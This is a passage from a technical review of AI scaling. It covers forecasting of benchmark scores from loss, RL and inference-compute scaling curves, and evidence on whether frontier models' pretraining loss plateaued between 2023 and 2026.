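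These results count strongly against the idea that emergent abilities are unpredictable, because some of the models used in the fits scored only slightly above chance. But the method forecasts one score from other scores, so a model has to be trained and tested on the standard benchmarks before its levels on the three factors are known. A developer planning a run would have to estimate those levels by extending the model family's trend with compute, which reintroduces the errors of ordinary extrapolation.

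*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well 31 public models compressed recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers. It measured compression in bits per character, which is loss in other units. Among the general-purpose models, the average score on 12 benchmarks fell nearly in a straight line as bits per character rose, with a correlation of −0.93. The typical distance from the line was 3.1 points, although the models differed in size, tokenizer and training data.

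That figure measures how well the line fits models already on the graph, not the error in forecasting new ones. The models cover a narrow range, from about 0.40 to 0.54 bits per character. Because scores have to stay between 0 and 100 percent, the line can't stay straight forever and is probably the middle of an S-curve. Huang and colleagues tested only well-trained models with no training beyond pretraining, and only on short contexts. They left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models seemed to have been trained on some of the test material.

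The compressed text also has to match the task. When the researchers predicted mathematics scores from how well models compressed ordinary web pages, the correlation weakened to −0.62 and the typical error grew to 9 points.

### Why many tasks resist

Lourie and colleagues found that only 18 of 46 tasks improved predictably, using results from the same experiments that produced the accurate average forecast. Gadre and colleagues, who ran those experiments, tested their models on all 46 tasks, but their main average included only the 17 on which a small model scored at least 10 points above chance.

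The count of 18 comes from a somewhat strict test. Lourie and colleagues required a close fit to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, which excluded tasks whose scores stayed flat and then rose sharply. An S-curve might fit some of those tasks, but not ones whose scores fell, or rose and then fell.

Lourie and colleagues' results on changes of setup are harder to explain away. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure every model's loss on the same text, and the choice of that text can reverse the conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on text from C4. With the same models and the same CoQA scores, the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when loss was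 measured on computer code.

Small differences in the test also affected the trends. Ten of the tasks appeared in another team's experiments, where three showed a noticeably different trend. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell irregularly in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in the other, where the questions had a different number of options.

In a 2024 study of multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer and colleagues followed individual questions across five model families to measure how much the wrong options weaken the link between compute and scores. For about 90 percent of ARC Challenge questions, the log probability of the right answer closely tracked compute, with a correlation above 0.75. After they rescaled the probabilities so that those of the listed options added up to 1, as scoring requires, only about 40 percent of questions tracked compute that closely. Marking each answer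 right or wrong weakened the link further.

One possible remedy is to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options as well. Bhagia and colleagues tried a version of this, using a loss that takes wrong answers into account. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the forecast error fell from 9.4 to 5.4 percent on ARC Easy but rose from 1.3 to 18.3 percent on MMLU. Schaeffer and colleagues may be right about the cause even though this remedy isn't reliable. Their result also concerns single questions, and a benchmark with thousands of questions averages out much of the noise.

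### Upper limits and learned forecasters

Two models with the same compute can have very different scores, so Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimated how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, 2026). They used about 5,000 existing results and tested more than 2,000 other models, almost all of which had been trained further after pretraining. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve that 98 percent of models should fall below. They didn't use the very best scores because outliers are common.

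At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves put the limit at 83 percent on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54 percent on the hardest problems in the MATH collection, and 42 percent on GPQA (a set of difficult science questions). The researchers tested whether such limits last by fitting curves to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent.

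That test is easy to pass on its own. A curve drawn far above every model would have 100 percent of them below it, missing the intended share by only 2 points. A flat line that ignored compute missed it by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. A second measure provides better evidence because it also penalizes a curve for being too far from the scores, and it stayed stable on the same four benchmarks.

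Most of the periods were only three months long, but in a longer check on models released up to March 2026, the old limits still held for most tasks. These checks all tested forecasts across time. The period-by-period tests covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already reached, so they don't show whether the curves extend to larger runs.

Mathematics was the main exception, because newer models kept exceeding the limit. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the best scores that models with 13 billion parameters could attain at the start and end of the period their data covers. The estimate rose from 3 to 94 percent on the hardest MATH problems, and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harter version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge. Some of this rise comes from more pretraining compute, since developers now train small models on much more text. But a forecast of mathematics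 scores from compute alone can go out of date quickly, because it assumes that training methods will stay the same.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed formulas with a small neural network trained to forecast scores. The network learned from 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks during training. For a new run, it predicts the scores over the last 80 percent of training from the model's scores over the first 20 percent and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens.

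The network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for ordinary S-curves fitted to each task. Hu and colleagues gave the S-curves an advantage, the true loss at each later point, but the S-curves did not use the new run's early scores. That disadvantage seems to explain much of the gap. On MMLU, a version of the network that used the early scores but no information about loss had an average error of 2.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the full network and 3.6 for the S-curve. The token probabilities helped more on HellaSwag, where they cut the error from 0.9 to 0.5 points.

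The network also gives a range for each forecast. The ranges meant to contain 80 percent of results contained 77.6 percent, so they were fairly accurate. But the network forecasts the rest of a run that has already begun, up to five times the compute used so far. Hu and colleagues did not use it to predict a larger model's scores before training.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports a similar gain from replacing average loss with other measures of a model's predictions. The researchers extrapolated OLMo 3 7B's ARC Challenge scores along its training run. The typical error was 13 points with an exponential curve based on loss, 7 with an S-curve based on loss, and 2 with an alternative measure.

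### What makes a score easier to forecast

The table compares the errors. They come from different tasks and use different units, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Source | What it forecast | Extrapolation range | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 on coding problems | at least 1,000 | no figure |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | ARC Challenge | 3,800 for loss, about 45 for score | slightly too low, no figure |
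| Bhagia and colleagues | eight single tasks | about 80 and 200 | about 4 points on average |
| Gadre and colleagues | average of 17 tasks | about 280 for loss, 24 for score | 0.05 to 2.9 percent of the error rate |
| Gadre and colleagues | single tasks | about 280 for loss, 24 for score | 2 to 82 percent of the error rate |
| Ruan and colleagues | four emergent tasks, from compute | varies by model | 11 to 35 points |
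| Ruan and colleagues | the same tasks, from other benchmarks | varies by model | 6 to 11 points |
| Hu and colleagues | 66 tasks, later in the same run | up to 5 | 2.0 points on average |

Averages over many tasks are easier to forecast than single tasks because forecasts that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. If the errors on 17 tasks were independent and about equally large, averaging would shrink them roughly fourfold. Random errors also average out more on tasks with more questions. OpenBookQA has only 500, so a score near 40 percent has a random error of about 2 points, and even a perfect forecast of the model's underlying ability could miss by that much. But a forecast of the average doesn't show which abilities will improve, and a developer worried about one dangerous skill needs to know that.

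Forecasts are also more accurate within one model family. When Hu and colleagues applied S-curves to families with different training data and designs, the errors were about four times as large as for new runs of a familiar kind. When the training recipe is fixed, forecasters may not even need to predict loss first. Zhang and colleagues cite 2025 work by Krajewski and colleagues in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in compute.

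Forecasts are more accurate over a short range, especially in the step from loss to score. Gadre and colleagues included one model with 1.4 billion parameters in that step. When they removed it, the range grew from about 24 to 280, and the error in their best forecast rose from 0.05 to 10.6 percent. Meta used Llama 2 models to shorten the range in the same way. Bhagia and colleagues also tested their ladder on a model with 32 billion parameters, at a range of about 600, and the errors were larger than for the two smaller targets.

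Finally, small models must already have some success at the task. OpenAI left out the problems that small models almost never solved, Gadre and colleagues picked tasks on which a small model already beat chance, and Bhagia and colleagues used an answer format that small models could handle. Their results are therefore little help in predicting when a model will first manage a task that every smaller model fails. If all the fitted scores are at chance, many different S-curves fit them equally well, and those curves start to rise at different points.

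## Does compute spent on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning follow the same pattern?

Nearly all of these forecasts start from pretraining compute, but developers now also spend compute on reinforcement learning (RL) and on letting the finished model reason for longer before it answers. Both can change a model's scores greatly without changing its pretraining loss, so they need separate scaling curves.

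In RL on mathematics, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The usual measure of progress is the pass rate, which, unlike the loss, has a known limit of 100 percent.

Pretraining still matters because RL starts from the pretrained model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with a lower pretraining loss had higher pass rates after the same amount of RL. The relationship was looser before RL and became more regular as RL compute grew. An RL curve therefore applies only to the base model it was measured on.

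### An S-curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a law that could predict a long RL run from its early part. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being an hour of work by one chip. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of these and measured the pass rate on them every 100 training steps, with 16 attempts at each problem. They fitted

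R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. This is the S-curve used earlier for task scores, rescaled to run from R₀ to A. For the team's final recipe, B was about 2, so going from 10 to 90 percent of the possible gain takes about nine times as much compute.

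When B is above 1, the formula starts with a super-linear phase. The runs don't confirm this phase, because the team usually fitted the curve only from about 1,500 GPU-hours onward. Before that, during the first pass through the problems, the pass rate rose quickly and almost linearly.

The largest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half predicted a ceiling of 64.5 percent, and the second half followed the curve closely. The method also worked on Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, where a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the pass rate up to 45,000. These predictions extrapolated compute by factors of 2 and 2.8, much smaller than the factor of 10,000 for GPT-4's loss. They also continued a run already under way, which is easier than predicting how a new model will perform.

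The choice of formula mattered a lot. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law with a ceiling, A − D/C^B, to the same run, whose performance leveled off near 65 percent.

| Formula | Fitted range (GPU-hours) | Predicted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1,500 to 50,000 | 100 percent |
| Power law | 5,000 to 50,000 | 74 percent |
| S-curve | either range | 64.5 percent |

The two formulas are nearly identical at high compute, but the power law drops without limit as compute decreases. Fitting it to the early points therefore distorts its estimate of the ceiling.

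The ceiling also depends on how the developer trains the model. The table shows the main effects that the team found.

| Change | Fitted ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | much higher | passed the smaller model's result with a sixth of the compute |
| Solutions of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | higher | slower at first |
| Larger batches | higher | slower at first |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | 61 percent instead of 52 | no clear gain |
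| Different loss function, which sets how strongly each solution changes the weights | much higher | faster |
| Less idle time between writing solutions and training on them | about the same | much faster |
| More attempts per problem, fewer problems per batch | no change | no change |

Some of these effects depend on the rest of the recipe. When the team reversed one choice at a time in its final recipe, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, most versions had about the same ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they approached it. Even reversing the loss function or the extra precision left the ceiling about the same, although both had raised it a lot in a simpler recipe. Based on three repeats of the final recipe, the error in the fitted ceiling is about 2 points, so smaller differences mean little.

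A training recipe that looks better early can also level off at a lower score, as small batches did. In the same small-batch run, scores on other tests stopped improving while the pass rate on the held-back problems was still rising.

### A straight line that fits just as well

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a simpler formula:

R(C) = R₀ + k·log(C/C₀)

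Under this formula, every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, and there is no ceiling.

They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to test scores from the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas were often almost indistinguishable. Across five tests and two runs, the straight line fitted slightly better in three of the ten cases, even though it has one fewer constant to adjust.

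The table shows how late they separate, using the scores that the published constants imply for the mathematics-only run on AIME 2024, a competition exam for American high school students. The fitted range ends a little after the third row.

| GPU-hours | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 25.1 percent | 25.0 percent |
| 1,600 | 29.5 percent | 29.0 percent |
| 3,200 | 32.7 percent | 32.9 percent |
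| 6,400 | 34.5 percent | 36.8 percent |
| 32,000 | 35.9 percent | 45.9 percent |

Under the S-curve, this run is nearly finished at 3,200 GPU-hours. Under the straight line, another tenfold increase in compute would add 13 points.

When Cheng and colleagues continued the two runs, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line. Scores in the run that included coding problems began to level off, so the straight line overestimated them by more and more. Both formulas were less reliable on coding and planning tests than on mathematics.

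The researchers have a theory of why the formulas are so hard to tell apart. In their simplified account, a model picks a strategy and then carries it out, and RL makes the strategies that earn rewards more likely. They prove that both formulas approximate this process over a limited range, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the square of the range's width. Neither formula is always better. The proof covers training on a single problem, so it is more an explanation of the pattern than a guide to real training runs.

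Some of the fitted ceilings plainly do not measure a real limit on performance. For the mathematics-only run on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the best fit has a ceiling of 100 percent and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours. For the run with coding problems, the same scores on that test give a ceiling of 48.5 percent if compute is counted in GPU-hours and 38.0 percent if it is counted in training steps.

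Even a well-fitted ceiling applies only to the data used in that training run. On AIME 2024, the mathematics-only run had a fitted ceiling of 36.1 percent, but the run that included coding problems had already scored 46.2 percent by step 200.

To show that RL has saturated, a developer needs scores from the flat part of the curve, not just a formula that predicts one. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues comes close, but only for one model, one recipe and one set of problems. Claims that RL gains will not level off need the same care, because the middle of an S-curve looks straight.

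The measured effect of training also depends on how many attempts the model gets. On AIME 2024, mathematics training raised the share of problems that Qwen solved on a single attempt from 16 to 33 percent. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved 27 of the 30 and the trained model only 25. That drop is weak evidence of lost ability, since it comes from two problems, one of which the original model had solved only three times and the other only once. On another reasoning task, BoxNet, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 percent after training.

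With four attempts, the original model solved 32 percent of the AIME 2024 problems, about as many as the trained model solved with one attempt. Using more compute to answer can therefore provide some of the same gain as RL, if someone can tell which attempt is right.

### More compute for each answer

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1, made this kind of scaling widely known. It plots o1's accuracy on AIME against RL compute in one graph and against the compute used for thinking in another. Accuracy rises smoothly in both, but the compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the 2024 problems with one attempt at each, 83 percent when taking the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93 percent when using a learned scoring function to choose from 1,000 attempts.

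How far such a curve continues depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. Models could summarize their earlier work when they ran out of context, and could submit new answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain on five of the benchmarks from raising the budget above the usual maximum. The last column divides that gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

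| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
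| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the end. The gain was only 1.3 points, but the budget had risen by little more than a third. HealthBench scores stayed almost flat with a budget 600 times as large, at least with this method. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the team used only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

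McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if it is rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens at the largest budget. By this standard, all ten models tested on 71 hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a longer, 32-step simulated attack, the curves for two of the five models had flattened by 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the steps.

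The rules of a test can also cause a plateau. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points from the larger budget when they were told whether each submission was right, but only 8.3 when they weren't. A limit on time or on the number of turns can also flatten a curve.

These curves can't fall, because a task counts as solved once any submission is right. When a test scores only one final answer, accuracy sometimes declines with longer reasoning. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two open models with 32 billion parameters did best on AIME problems with about 12,000 thinking tokens and became less accurate with more.

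Extra thinking also does little for questions that depend on knowing a fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher settings, with almost no change in accuracy. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained more than 6 points on one test when their token budget rose from 256 to 1,024, mainly because they had been running out of tokens before they finished. Larger budgets brought no further improvement.

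Where extra compute does help, each further gain requires much more of it. AISI found that every doubling of the token budget raised success rates on its hacking tasks by about the same number of percentage points. Success rates again rise in a roughly straight line against the log of compute, so each gain of that size takes twice as many tokens as the one before.

Newer models can make use of larger token budgets. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models leveled off first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of a hacking task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14.

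Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, is less optimistic and finds a plateau for models from every half-year period. The analysis averages the ten best scores at each level of token use, so different points on a curve can come from different models. A curve may turn down only because weaker models used the most tokens. McFadyen and colleagues varied the token budget for each model separately, which is a better test of whether more tokens help. Both studies found that the useful budget has generally grown.

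Ruiloba Portilla also estimates how well longer reasoning can substitute for training compute. To score 70 percent on GPQA's science questions, models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens (1.6 million instead of 111,000).

### How expensive are gains from RL?

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) argues that RL gives much poorer returns than longer thinking. Ord starts from OpenAI's two o1 graphs and estimates that each covers a hundredfold increase in compute. That increase raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent when spent on thinking, but only from about 33 to 66 percent when spent on RL. At half the slope, RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so matching a hundredfold increase in thinking takes 10,000 times as much RL.

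A later OpenAI graph fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Ord suggests that gains take this much compute because a model learns something from every token in pretraining, but in RL it may generate thousands of tokens before it gets feedback on whether the answer was right.

Ord also compares RL with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much compute. Earlier estimates equate the gain from each step with the gain from about 1,000 times as much reasoning. By Ord's ratio, RL would need a million times as much compute to produce the same gain.

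This last figure depends heavily on the first step. If RL needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as thinking, instead of twice as many, it would fall from a million to about 30,000. Ord read the slopes from graphs with few points and no numbers on the compute axis, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out.

Epoch AI also objects that better methods can make the slope steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the final recipe improved more than twice as fast with the logarithm of compute as an older method called GRPO. If OpenAI similarly doubled its slope, scaling RL would improve performance as quickly as scaling thinking on Ord's measure, and the required increase in RL compute would fall from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. This is only a possibility, because the experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3.

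In another reply, Epoch AI agrees with Ord that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, which add to the cost of every use. But it estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. These savings apply to abilities that some model has already reached, and they don't make the first model to reach the next level any cheaper.

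Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that longer outputs may not be a sign of inefficiency, because bigger tasks take more work for people as well as for models. If a task takes a person ten times as long and a model ten times as many tokens, the model's cost relative to the person's hasn't changed. Greenblatt sees diminishing returns only when a model needs ever more tokens for small improvements on the same task. AISI's data give the argument some support, since the fewest tokens any model needed for a task grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take.

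Ord's point about budgets holds whatever the exact slope is. Increasing RL was cheap at first because RL was a tiny share of the cost of training. If RL adds 1 percent to the cost of pretraining, using ten times as much raises the total by only about 9 percent. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, which Ord thinks xAI had reached with Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. With a steeper slope, developers would get more ability for that money, but they still couldn't repeat the cheap increases of the first reasoning models.

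## Did frontier models reach a plateau between 2023 and 2026?

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly fell between March 2023 and late 2025, then dropped quickly in 2026. The company's models became more capable the whole time, largely through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Outsiders saw the loss figures only in November 2026, so for two years the argument about a plateau relied on leaks, interviews and impressions of new models.

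### The slowdown reports

In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Within days, Bloomberg reported that new models at Google and Anthropic had also fallen short of expectations. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At a conference that December, he predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on.

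These reports didn't make clear whether the large models had ended with a higher loss than the scaling law predicted, or had reached the predicted loss and still done worse on tasks than people had hoped. A higher loss would mean that something was wrong with the law or the training run. If the models reached the predicted loss, the law held and people had expected too much improvement on tasks.

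OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its prices for developers were 30 times those of GPT-4o for input text and 15 times for output, yet it scored lower than the small reasoning model o3-mini in competition mathematics. Less than two months later, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, also disappointed many people who had expected another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, so it was a poor test of whether bigger pretraining runs still yielded worthwhile gains.

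### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki published the first direct evidence on 22 November 2026, a chart of loss on held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team had already preferred loss on internal code to public benchmarks, because models had often seen the benchmark questions during training.

The chart covers 13 models. The table shows some of them, with figures that the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores are on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

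| Model | Released | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | late 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model | unreleased | 0.732 | |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than the OpenAI models released before it and for the rest of 2025, so a larger pretraining run still lowered the loss. OpenAI then went back to cheaper models with a higher loss and improved them with RL. The plateau therefore partly reflects which models the company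 chose to sell.

Even so, GPT-4.5's loss partly supports the 2024 reports. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, said when the model came out that each half step in the version number meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute. With the exponent in Microsoft's law, 0.177, ten times the compute removes a third of the reducible loss. The loss fell by only about 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. For that to be a third of the reducible loss, the irreducible loss would have to be about 0.81, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached a loss well below that. Either OpenAI's exponent was much smaller than Microsoft's, or GPT-4.5 did worse than a well-trained model of its size should have, or the two losses aren't comparable.

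Two days after Pachocki's article, Cotra and Denain published the two-line fit for METR in which loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. Going from o3's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's took 19 months, but would have taken more than six years at the earlier rate. The fit leaves out OpenAI's unreleased model, whose loss is even lower.

The ratio of seven between those rates is less certain than the change of direction, and METR puts it at about 4 to 10, according to 机器之心. The earlier line also fits poorly, because the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered the loss by about 0.08, more than the line falls in the whole period before the break. The loss had one large drop in four months and then barely changed for more than two and a half years, apart from GPT-4.5.

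### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December Kaplan responded to OpenAI's disclosure by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 | |
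| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
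| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The curve's downward bend in 2026 appears milder than OpenAI's, although 机器之心 describes it as sharp. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. If the comparison ends with the internal model of November instead, the rate is 0.043 a year, about twice the earlier one. But that compares released models with an unreleased one, and a company has a model in house for some time before selling it.

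The three internal models make a fairer series, and their loss fell at a rate of about 0.05 a year. But three points over three months are very little evidence, and there is no matching series of internal models from earlier years.

Anthropic's curve also has a flat stretch, because the three Sonnet models have the same loss to three decimal places. They may well share a pretrained base. The flat stretch across those releases lasted at most eight months, much less than OpenAI's.

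Both charts have time on the horizontal axis, so neither tests a compute scaling law. A company's models can all follow the same law and still produce a flat line if each new model is trained with the same compute, or a steep line if the company suddenly uses much more.

### Why did loss fall faster in 2026?

The table gives a rough estimate of how much more compute OpenAI would have needed, with unchanged methods, to go from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to the two lowest values on OpenAI's chart. It is based on the assumption that OpenAI's loss follows a scaling law with Microsoft's exponent of 0.177.

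| Assumed floor | To reach GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) | To reach the internal model (0.732) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.3 | 4.6 times | 6.6 times |
| 0.6 | 36 times | 110 times |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor for this text, and the answer depends heavily on it. If either of the lower two floors is right, no breakthrough is needed to explain the drop. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the rate that Ord uses, two years of progress would have the same effect as nine times as much compute, even if training runs didn't get any larger.

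gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that something like this happened. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That is close to the point where METR's two lines meet. GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model that shares its pretraining, followed five or six months later, and outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest runs take three or four months. So OpenAI could have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years' worth of ordinary improvements, and then caught up on compute in one or more larger runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but treats it as the explanation others have to beat, and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

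According to this account, the curve was flat for years because improvements were accumulating that OpenAI had not yet put into a large model, and it rose steeply over the months when OpenAI did so. The steep part should therefore end once the company has caught up, which a few more models would be enough to test.

Scaling up may matter less at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. 机器之心 reports that these include models that advanced the frontier. They used at most about five times as much compute as GPT-4, a 2023 model that took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and less than a ninth of the estimated compute of GPT-6 Astra.

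If so, better algorithms and data must account for a large part of Anthropic's progress. Kaplan draws the same conclusion, and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. But Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL, most of which isn't counted in the total for one training run. There is only small-scale evidence on how the gains divide between algorithms and data, such as Patel and Han's finding that data contributed about three times as much as algorithms.

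AI systems may themselves have sped up AI research. METR studied this with inside access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

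Outsiders can't properly check the argument because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Two people have offered other interpretations of the public parts.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from METR's estimate that AI caused 80 percent of the speed-up. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

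software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labor and compute both double, progress doubles, but labor contributes only a factor of 1.46 and compute a factor of 1.37. Accounting for this growth in compute brings AI's share of the speed-up below half. Tadepalli says the result doesn't depend on this particular formula.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's AECI scores. The points fit METR's faster trend of 29 points a year. They also fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. By dprkay's account, METR had ruled out a jump alone but not a jump combined with a milder acceleration. A jump from a larger model would be an effect of scale, and it wouldn't have to repeat.

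AI help is a weaker explanation than the delayed scale-up for OpenAI's loss in particular. If Spud did combine two years of research, much of it dates from 2024 and 2025, when AI tools could do less.

### Could the bend be a measurement error?

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out text is small.

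A small test set makes each point less precise. But all the models predict the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises every model's loss, and the differences between models are more reliable than the losses themselves. Random error would also be more likely to scatter the points than to produce a series of improvements in 2026.

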